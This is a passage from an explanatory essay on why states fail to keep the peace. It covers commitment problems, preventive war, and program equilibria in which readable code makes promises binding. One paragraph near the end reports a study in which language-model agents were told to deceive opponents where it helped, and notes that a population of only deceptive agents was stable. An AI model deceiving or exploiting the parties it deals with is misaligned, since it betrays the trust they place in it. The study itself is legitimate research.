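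The result is provisional because one step in the proof appears to be wrong. The paper claims that only members with an alarming memory would pay for the message, but by its own formula, members with a reassuring memory would gain more from sending it. The paper also shows that free messages have no effect in its model, where only one side speaks and every speaker wants the listener to hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk works because both sides speak and some of them want to match what the other does.

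False memories matter in this model because a group uses them to judge what the other group is like. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three problems: uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, errors in observing its actions, and uncertainty about its beliefs. A state that can read its neighbour's goals does not have to infer them from a border incident that it may have misjudged. But it may still fear that the neighbour has misjudged it. That fear will remain unless the neighbour can also read the first state's goals and both states know that each can read the other's.

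### When ignorance keeps signals honest

Most models of reassurance assume that everyone knows which actions count as cooperative. Haynes and Yoder (2020), in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, point out that which actions count often depends on what the other side wants. They argue that if neither side knows the other's preferences, neither has much reason to pretend, because neither knows what to pretend to be. They illustrate this with the split between China and the Soviet Union.

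Suppose A has to support either open trade or a closed regional bloc. A gains 1 if it supports the policy it prefers, and 2 if B comes to trust it. B will trust A if A supports the policy B prefers. If A thinks B is equally likely to prefer either policy, both choices are equally likely to win B's trust, so A does best to support the one it prefers. B can then learn A's preference from A's choice.

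If A can read B's preference and finds that it differs from its own, A gains 2 and loses 1 by pretending to agree. B can then no longer assume that A's choice reflects A's preference. A gains from pretending even with an imperfect reading, as long as it is more than 75 percent sure that B prefers the other policy.

One-sided reading can therefore make it harder for the other side to learn anything. This happens when the state that can read its rival is also the one that needs to reassure it. If B could read A, B would not have to rely on A's choice of policy, whether or not A could also read B. So a state that agrees to let a rival read its goals may want to make sure that it can read the rival's too.

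### Present and future goals

Reading a rival's present goals removes the need to hedge against what it wants now, including any hostile aims it is hiding until it becomes stronger. Yoder notes that China showed few signs of wanting to overturn the international order in the early 2000s, but that some American observers thought even a hostile China would have cooperated while its power was growing. In his account, the United States hedged because it could not tell whether China was hostile. If it could have read Chinese leaders' goals, it would have known whether they were hiding hostile aims.

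The United States would still have had to guess what China would want later. If weapons take years to build, a state has to decide whether to arm before it can read the government it may have to face. In the earlier example, a state with an arming cost of 0.3 should arm if it thinks there is more than a 26 percent chance that its rival will have armed by then. This holds even if it can see that the rival's present government is peaceful. If both states are in this position, both will arm.

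## The view that promises would stay unreliable even if goals were known

A state may arm against a peaceful neighbour because the neighbour's goals could change. Fearon's second explanation for war applies even if each state knows exactly what the other wants and neither's goals will ever change. They can still end up at war if one of them will later gain by breaking the deal that would have kept the peace. No authority can force states to keep their agreements the way courts and police enforce contracts within a country.

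He says this can happen when one state is growing stronger than the other, when whoever attacks first has a large advantage, or when the disputed territory is itself a source of military strength.

### Preventive war

In a preventive war, a declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. Suppose a declining state and a rising state have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 to divide next year. If they fight this year, the declining state wins with probability 0.8, and the winner keeps both prizes. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting this year is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the rising one. By next year, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2.

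The two states would have 2 to share if they kept the peace, but only 1.8 if they fought. For example, the declining state could take the whole stake this year and 0.6 of it next year, for a total of 1.6, leaving 0.4 for the rising state. Both would then be 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

But next year, a war over the remaining stake will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining state. The rising state can then offer it 0.1 instead of the promised 0.6 and keep 0.9 for itself. The declining state can therefore expect at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 over the two years, which is less than 1.5, so it attacks.

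The declining state can work this out because it knows the rising state's goals. Suppose it could not read them and thought the rising state might be honest, meaning that it would always keep its promises. Waiting would be worth 1.6 if the rising state was honest and 1.1 if it wasn't, so the declining state would keep the peace if it thought honesty at least 80 percent likely. If it then became able to read the rising state's goals and learned that the rising state was not honest, it would attack, and the ability to read goals would have caused a war.

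Reading goals can also save the deal, because a state may value its own honesty. The rising state gains 0.5 by breaking its promise. If it values honesty more than that, it will keep its word, and a declining state that can see this has no reason to attack. The argument that promises would stay unreliable is therefore strongest for agents that care about little besides the stakes.

Fearon notes that the declining state has a commitment problem too. It would like to bind itself now to fight next year over any low offer, but both sides know that next year it will prefer accepting 0.1 to fighting. In this example, even a binding threat would not be enough. The rising state could expect 0.7 from a war next year, so it would concede at most 0.3. The declining state's total would then be at most 1.3, still less than 1.5.

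The rising state may do better by limiting its growth. Suppose it gives up enough of its new strength that the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.7. The declining state can then count on 0.6 next year, so it will keep the peace in return for slightly more than 0.9 this year. The rising state ends up with almost 0.5, compared with 0.3 from a war. Fearon sees something similar in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain too. The rising state could also solve the problem by binding its later decisions, as some computer programs may be able to do.

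A declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack. In the example, there would be no war next year, because the declining state would accept 0.1. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over the Americans.

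How often this leads to war is less clear. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone would have known it had no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. However, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made them much more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

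Some writers think a race for advanced AI could cause a power shift of this kind. A state that expected its rival to gain a lasting military lead from AI might attack first, even if it could see that the rival did not want to conquer it. The strength of this argument depends on how large and sudden the lead would be.

### Powell's condition

Powell argues that all three of Fearon's situations lead to war through the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. To state his condition, let MR(t) be what the rising state can guarantee itself at time t by fighting, and let MD(t) be the same for the declining state. T is the total value of everything they have to share from time t onwards, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with the present one. If they gave both periods equal weight, δ would be 1. Some costly conflict is then unavoidable if

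δMR(t+1) − MR(t) > T − [MR(t) + MD(t)]

The left side is how much the rising state's value for war grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what peace saves compared with war. The two states cannot keep the peace if power shifts by more in one period than peace would save them.

The condition follows from the most that the rising state can credibly offer. It can hand over the whole present stake and promise a share of future stakes, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in the next period than it could then get by fighting. If this best offer is worth less than MD(t), the declining state fights.

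In the example, δ is 1 and T is 2. The rising state's value for war grows from 0.3 this year to 0.7 next year, an increase of 0.4. The surplus is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, which is less than that increase, so no way of bargaining can prevent the war.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the rising state's value for war would grow by 0.1, which is less than the surplus. Peace would then be possible, but only if the declining state makes the final offer next year. It could then get 0.6, for a total of 1.6, and would have no reason to attack. If the rising state made the final offer, the declining state would get only 0.4, and its total of 1.4 would still be worse than war.

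Powell also gives a simpler condition for patient states that divide a stake in every period, indefinitely. If war destroys a fraction d of the total they share, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the total, and just over 5 points if it destroys a twentieth.

The political scientist Kai Quek has since tested whether people in a laboratory respond to power shifts in this way.

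### First-strike advantages

A pre-emptive war begins because each side wants to attack before the other does. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help as they often do elsewhere, because a gunslinger who is betrayed and killed can't retaliate later.

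Suppose the two people with $100 to divide, who would each lose $20 in a fight, have even chances of winning if they attack at the same moment, but anyone who attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $40 to each, so only splits that give both at least $40 are safe. If the first attacker wins 75 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to each, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight with even odds, but each would do better still by accepting the split and then attacking.

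In a stag hunt, two states that can read each other's goals may be able to trust each other. When the first-strike advantage is large enough, however, each side wants to attack even if it knows that the other currently has no plan to.

In Powell's account, a side that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts power toward the rival. If the first attacker wins 75 percent of the time, waiting can cut a side's chance of winning from 75 to 25 percent.

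Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every peaceful settlement. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of safe settlements and make other problems, such as hidden resolve, more dangerous. If attacking first reduces a state's losses in a war but doesn't improve its chances of winning, the range still narrows, but Fearon finds no commitment problem.

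### Territory that brings future power

In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Fearon suggests that both sides might have preferred a limited concession to this war if Stalin could have committed himself to demanding nothing more.

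Readable goals might have helped if Stalin had wanted only a safer Leningrad. But if he wanted anything else from Finland, even mildly, gaining the islands would have made it easier to get. Fearon adds that private information also caused trouble in these negotiations, so it is hard to tell how much of the war came from the commitment problem.

Powell reports a result from a later model of Fearon's in which states can avoid war even though each concession weakens the state that makes it and invites another demand. In this model, the chance of winning a war depends on how much land each state holds. If each small piece of land shifts that chance by only a small amount, the states never fight. One state gives up land step by step, and at every step it is no worse off than if it had gone to war.

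War becomes possible when a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, sharply shifts the odds of winning. Powell finds that how large the shift must be depends on which state makes the offers. If the state demanding land makes them, any jump in the odds can lead to war between patient states. If the state giving up the land makes them, it keeps what is saved by avoiding war, so it will accept a larger loss of power before fighting. In that case, if war would destroy a fifth of the total value, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points for war to occur.

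### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon allowed that two states might fight over something they could not divide, although he thought this rare. Powell cites others who give the idea more weight. Ron Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as indivisible, and Monica Toft explains ethnic violence in a similar way.

Powell thinks indivisibility cannot explain war by itself. Suppose two princes want the same throne. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the kingdom's value. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Tossing a coin for the throne would give each the same chance without the destruction, so the toss is worth 0.5. War is in effect a destructive lottery, and both sides would prefer a peaceful one with the same odds. This holds even for leaders who enjoy gambling, so the argument doesn't need Fearon's assumption that states don't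 enjoy it.

As with the coin toss between A and B, the loser would still rather fight than accept nothing. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both sides would save money by going to an arbitrator, but arbitration is useless if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. He therefore counts indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three explanations for war to two.

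The princes would need a way to share the throne if indivisibility were the problem, but if the problem is commitment, they need a way to make the loser accept the result. Reading each other's goals gives them neither, and each prince learns in advance that the other would refuse to accept defeat.

### Governments, arms and the price of peace

A state may also be unable to settle because its leaders cannot trust their rivals at home. Suppose a government has a 0.7 probability of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1. The country as a whole expects 0.56 from war and its enemy expects 0.24, so both countries would gain from any settlement that gives the first country between 0.56 and 0.76.

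Now suppose that whoever governs the first country takes 90 percent of what the country gets, and the opposition takes 10 percent. The government has an even chance of staying in office if it settles, and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. To the government, a settlement is worth half of the country's share, while war is worth about 0.46. It will therefore refuse any share below 0.92, and the enemy would rather fight than offer that much. The opposition could prevent the war by promising to compensate the government after taking office, but in Powell's model it cannot make that promise credible. The enemy could read everyone's goals and still have no offer that both it and the government would prefer to war.

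A shift in power is the common cause of Fearon's three commitment problems, but Powell describes another that involves no such shift. Two states may be able to deter each other for as long as they keep paying for weapons, but the cost never ends. If a war would destroy 20 percent of their combined resources and they have to spend 25 percent on arms every year, at least one of them will prefer to fight, provided it is patient enough. In 1953, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

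### Wars between sides that know each other

Long civil wars support Powell's view that hidden information is often not the main obstacle to a settlement. He quotes a later study in which Fearon argues that after a few years of war, the fighters usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve. If ignorance were the only problem, they should then be able to settle. But of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten.

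Powell also asks what would have happened if Hitler had been certain that Britain would fight. Hitler had ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939 but cancelled it the day before, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready for war. He attacked a week later, still hoping Britain would stay out. Powell thinks that if Hitler had known in the spring that Britain would stand firm, he would probably not have forced a crisis that year.

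In Powell's view, knowing that Britain would fight would have led Hitler to change the date of the war more than its likelihood. Hitler expected to complete his armament programme by about 1943 to 1945 and planned to be ready by then for a confrontation with Britain. When he attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, he did so because it had refused to come to terms, not because he thought it was weak. Powell accepts that this is a judgement about events that never happened. Even a delay could have mattered, since much else might have changed by 1943.

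### Current and future intentions

In the models of Fearon and Powell, promises fail even though nobody's goals change. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, adds a different reason for distrust. He argues that neither a state's domestic politics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. By intentions he means a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term, and he distinguishes current intentions from future ones. He summarises the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security.

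Rosato thinks that current intentions are hard to learn because only a few people in each government know them, and these people can keep them secret or lie. Indirect evidence is little better:

- Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance in Europe.
- States that share an ideology still fight each other. Rosato counts Germany as one of five liberal great powers that fought in the First World War, with the other four on the opposite side.
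- States rarely disarm enough to prove that they are peaceful, and a disarmament conference in 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive.
- Both aggressive and peaceful states have reasons to mislead. An aggressive state may want to seem harmless, while a peaceful one may want to seem dangerous in order to deter attack.

Rosato regards future intentions as a much bigger problem than present ones. New leaders may come to power, or the current ones may change their minds. New technology or a change of alliances may also give a government reason to rethink its plans. He concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is almost inevitable if China keeps rising.

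Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen disputed his argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). All four had written about conditions under which states can come to trust each other, Kydd in his work on reassurance. Glaser has argued that realism, the theory that states must look after their own security, need not lead to pessimism about China's rise. Haas and Owen have studied how shared ideology affects which states see each other as threats.

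Rosato (2021) returned to the dispute in a book that examines supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time. One chapter, *Against Optimism*, addresses the claim that several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. In principle, they can if they are independent. Suppose a state thinks its neighbour is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and then sees five independent clues, each twice as likely to come from a peaceful state. The chance that the neighbour is peaceful rises to 97 percent. But a hostile state that wants to seem peaceful may fake several clues at once, so that they are no longer independent.

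Rosato may also set the standard too high by asking whether states can be confident. In the arming example, a state with an arming cost of 0.3 could stay unarmed despite a one-in-four chance that its rival would arm. A state can tolerate less doubt when it would lose more by being wrong, and great powers may have a lot to lose.

### Which doubts would survive

If states could read each other's goals, much of Rosato's argument about present intentions would no longer apply. It would not matter that leaders keep secrets or that their weapons could be used for either attack or defense, because other states would not have to infer their goals from indirect evidence.

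He would still be partly right that knowing a state's goals reveals little about its plans. As he notes, a state that wants only security may pursue it peacefully or may try to eliminate its rivals, so learning that it "wants security" would not show which it will do. Others would learn much more from its full payoffs, including what it would give up to avoid a war, because they could often work out whether attacking would be worthwhile for it. If several plans would serve it equally well, they would have to read its plan too.

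Rivals that knew a state's goals would also have to keep up with changes in its circumstances. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) includes the argument that China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed the same. A rival that knew those goals exactly might have predicted this, much as the declining state in the two-period example predicts that the rising one will break its promise. But predicting such a change does not prevent it, and may give the rival a reason to attack before it happens.

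Changes in the goals themselves are harder to predict. Suppose a neighbour's present government is plainly peaceful, but each election has a 10 percent chance of replacing it with a hostile government that then stays in power. After three elections, the chance that the neighbour is hostile is 27 percent. If a hostile neighbour would be armed by then, a state with an arming cost of 0.3 should start building weapons, because its threshold for doing so is 26 percent. Reading the present government's goals more accurately would not change this unless it also showed who was likely to replace that government.

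## The view that readable decision procedures would make promises binding

In the example of preventive war, the declining state attacked because it could see that the rising state would gain by breaking its promise a year later. Reading the rising state's goals only confirmed this. But suppose the rising state had handed next year's decision to a computer program that the declining state could read. The declining state could then check what the program would do, instead of having to work out what the rising state would want next year.

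Some game theorists and computer scientists think readable decision procedures can supply the commitment missing from Fearon's and Powell's models. They mostly study computer programs, because a program's text determines how it will choose.

### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other player's program and outputs an action, such as cooperating or defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces program games back to work by McAfee in 1984. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004.

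Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, which pays 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. The two players play it only once. Suppose B submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." A's payoff then depends on its own program as follows:

| A's program | A's action | B's action | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
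| An exact copy of B's | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Any other program that defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Any other program that cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |

If either player submits the copy, the other does best to submit it too, so the two copies are a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. In the ordinary game, A could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting while B cooperated. Here A can't defect without changing its program's text, and any change makes B's program defect too. Neither player has to be honest or care about the other, and they don't need a court or a second round.

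Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always defects, A can do no better than defect as well. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of actions is an equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that always take those actions are a program equilibrium.

Exact matching is also fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that if two people write slightly different versions of the matching program, the versions will defect against each other, even if they differ by only a space. The players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which two governments with different constitutions could hardly do. A more useful program would detect that the other program is going to cooperate, however its author wrote it. Researchers have tried to do this using either mathematical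 proof or simulation.

### Programs that look for a proof

In 2014, Bárász and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, assuming unlimited computing time. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) limited the computing time in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Their main program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every possible proof up to k characters long and cooperates only if one of them shows that the other program will cooperate with it.

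No opponent can exploit DUPOC. It cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

When two copies of DUPOC meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. This is hard to foresee because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, about 95 percent thought that the search for a proof would fail and that both programs would defect.

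The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if it had a proof. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. "Both programs will cooperate" is a statement of this kind, because both copies of DUPOC would react to a proof of it by cooperating. In outline, the argument has four steps:

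1. Write a sentence, S, that means "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Since proofs can be checked mechanically, there is then also a proof that S has a proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
3. The programs are looking for just such a proof, so they will find it and cooperate. It follows that if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate. But that is exactly what S means, so this reasoning proves S.
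4. Since S now has a proof, step 2 gives a proof that both programs will cooperate. They find it, and they cooperate.

The argument is finite and doesn't require an endless chain in which each program reasons about the other's reasoning. Critch had shown earlier that a version of it still holds when the programs can only check proofs up to a certain length.

The same logic can also lead to conflict. Two copies of CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other, even though the program seems more generous because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they do. Critch and colleagues warn that something similar could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. If each is ready to defect as soon as it can predict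 that the other will, becoming transparent to each other could end the cooperation. They suggest that such institutions adopt policies more like DUPOC's before they reveal their inner workings.

Unlike the matching program, DUPOC can cooperate with programs written differently from itself. For example, it cooperates with a program that cooperates whenever it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. But DUPOC defects against a program whose code is too complicated to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. Players who expect to meet DUPOC therefore have a reason to submit programs that are easy to read.

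Checking every string of characters in alphabetical order would take far too long in practice, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the argument doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs start with the right proof, they finish in a fraction of a second.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could do something similar with a "cooperative affidavit". Representatives of each institution would inspect the other's policies, culture and staff. The representatives would then sign a document predicting that the institutions will cooperate, on the grounds that each has a policy of cooperating once it is sure the other will. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalties, so it works only if the inspectors are right about those policies. Its circular reasoning resembles a simpler proof of Löb's theorem, though Critch and colleagues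 only conjecture that such a proof exists.

### Proofs checked by machine

People easily make mistakes in arguments of this kind. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "If I cooperate, the other program will defect." In an exercise marked as easy, they asked what it does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. Since the other program always cooperates, the statement can only be true if the first program defects. The first program is therefore in effect searching for a proof of its own defection, and Löb's theorem implies that one exists. As a result, it exploits a harmless opponent, although its design suggests that it would defect only to protect itself.

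Duclaux and colleagues guard against such mistakes by writing their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but a faulty proof would fail the check no matter who or what wrote it. People still have to check that the definitions describe the intended programs.

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. CUPOD is DUPOC with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. They built a proof system in which swapping the two words in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. One program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, so the two programs always take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. Critch and colleagues had guessed this result but could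 not prove it, because their proof system did not treat the two words symmetrically.

Other pairings are unresolved. In some, one program has to prove that the other's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough for the first program to find.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Programs that earned more became more common. The outcomes of some pairings are unresolved, so they ran the simulation under two opposite assumptions about them. Under one, every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation, and under the other, about 96 percent did. In many populations DUPOC survived alongside programs that are easier to exploit, since all of them earn the same when everyone cooperates. These results depend partly on which programs the simulation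 included, but cooperation was nearly as common with the other sets they tried.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. The simplest version would then copy the opponent's action. But if two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither reaches a decision.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a small change that keeps programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability, say 5 percent, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that has a 5 percent chance of ending at every step, so the average chain is 20 programs long. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one after it, so both players always cooperate.

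With the payoffs above, a player who instead submits a program that always defects gets 5 when the other program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. The player would prefer a program that cooperates when simulated and defects in the actual game, but a program can't distinguish the two cases. One that cooperates at random half the time gets about 2.3 on average. Always cooperating gives 3, so the player does worse by deviating.

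Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation to proof for practical reasons. A simulating program is easy to write, and it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. It can also deal with a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But simulation requires a player to run the other side's decision procedure, and no government can run a copy of another government's cabinet. For states and firms, something like the affidavit seems more realistic.

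### Which agreements programs can support

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by some choice of strategies and each player gets at least what it could still get if the others did all they could to lower its payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so do outcomes that are far less equal. If A always cooperates and B cooperates only half the time, A gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. Two programs can enforce this arrangement if each plays its part when the other has the agreed text and defects when it doesn't. A would prefer the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation, but it would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Readable programs therefore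 make many agreements binding, but they don't determine which one the players will choose.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a similar result, the commitment folk theorem, in 2010. In their model, players choose commitment devices that can respond to each other. A player can choose its device at random and can decide whether to let the other side read it. Critch and colleagues report that the four researchers mainly had human institutions in mind, with examples such as legal contracts and price competition.

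Tennenholtz's proof relies on programs that compare texts, so the agreements it describes can be as fragile as the matching program. Cooper and colleagues asked how many of these agreements programs could support by simulating each other. Oesterheld's simulating program works poorly with three or more players. With three players, if each program simulates both others 95 percent of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. A program could simulate just one opponent at random, but if it saw that opponent defect, it wouldn't know whether the opponent was cheating or punishing the third player.

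Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many rounds of simulation take place, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, which brings the simulation closer to its end. Programs that share a list can support any possible outcome that gives every player more than its minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, programs that simulate each other can't support all the agreements in Tennenholtz's theorem.

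### The declining state and the gunslingers

In the preventive war example, fighting this year was worth 1.5 to the declining state and 0.3 to the rising one. Suppose the declining state takes the whole of this year's stake, and the rising state submits a program that will hand over a share x of next year's stake unless the declining state attacks. The declining state expects 1 + x from peace, which is better than war if x is above 0.5. The rising state keeps 1 − x, which is better than war if x is below 0.7. Any promised share between 0.5 and 0.7 would keep the peace and leave both states better off than war.

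The rising state gains from binding itself, because the declining state would attack if it read a less generous program. Only the rising state's program has to be readable, since only its promise is in doubt.

When each side is tempted to attack first, both programs may have to be readable. Suppose that in the $100 example the first attacker wins 75 percent of the time. An even split gives each person $50, while a surprise attack gives the attacker an expected $55 and the victim $5. If both attack at once, each expects $30. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the matching program solves it by keeping the even split only with an exact copy of itself. If both people submit that program, anyone who switches to a different one can expect at most $30.

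These solutions depend on two conditions. The first is that nobody can replace the program later. If the rising state can rewrite its program next year, the promise is no better than an ordinary one. Seeing the change may not help the declining state, because by then it would accept a reduced offer anyway. Rewriting the program would have to be impossible, or harm the rising state more than breaking its promise would benefit it.

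The gunslingers also have to worry about secret changes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, two fixed programs can sustain only outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game.

The second condition is that the program controls the promised act. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but it must also verify that the code controls the other robot's hand, because the program could output "cooperate" while the robot presses "defect". A smart contract, a program that transfers digital money automatically, can meet this condition for money it already holds, but it can't make an army leave a province. A government that let a program decide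 whether to withdraw would also have to show that its generals would obey.

Critch and colleagues answer the worry that this asks for too much openness by noting that ordinary game theory already assumes a great deal. Players in a one-shot game can reliably reach a Nash equilibrium only if each somehow knows what the other will do. Critch and colleagues argue that players who understand each other that well could use the same openness to show each other binding commitments and do better than the Nash equilibrium. But predicting what someone will do is easier than verifying that they can't do anything else. Two drivers may each know that the other will keep to the right, even though neither can prove that they are unable to swerve.

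### Experiments with programs and language models

Most programs have been bad at reading each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. Attempts to analyse the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. Language models may do better, because they can read both code and prose.

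Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand such programs. They used 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Models did worse on programs that choose partly at random. More recent models would probably score higher, but the task is much easier than predicting how a program will respond to any opponent it might meet.

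Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the two agents' programs played a ten-round game, and before the next stage each agent could read the other's code and revise its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

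The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kind of agent would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only deceptive agents. In a second game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take each other's, purely self-interested agents displaced both other kinds.

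This is weak evidence that reading code makes promises binding. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that mostly responded to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. Programs can do this in any repeated game by remembering earlier rounds, without reading code. The theory's more surprising claim is that players can cooperate in a game they play only once. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate.

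Glass's experiment uses a simpler game with no earlier rounds to remember. One player has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other or takes them all. Each strategy is a short document in plain English, and a language model reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires. The payoff from an amount v is ln(1 + v), so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. Sharing therefore lowers the first player's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other's by 3.43.

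Glass wrote up nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. A strategy that shares only with those that would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. The strategy that always shares came eighth with 48.1, and the one that always takes came last with 40.4. Two other language models each made the same decision in at least 78 of the 81 pairings.

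The ranking depends partly on which strategies were included. Seven of the nine share with some opponents and not others, and all seven refuse to share with the strategy that always takes. That strategy would have done better against more strategies that share with everyone. The payoffs also mean that a strategy gives up little by sharing.

When two copies of the winning strategy meet, each should share if the other would. Glass notes that this has two consistent solutions, one where both share and one where both take. DUPOC involves a similar circularity, but Löb's theorem determines the answer. In Glass's game, the language model had to choose, and chose sharing. If two real agents each used their own model to read the other, their cooperation could depend on whether both models resolved the circularity in the same way. The agents would also have to carry out what their documents required,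 whereas the language model's decision in the game was final.

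## The view that being read would weaken deterrence

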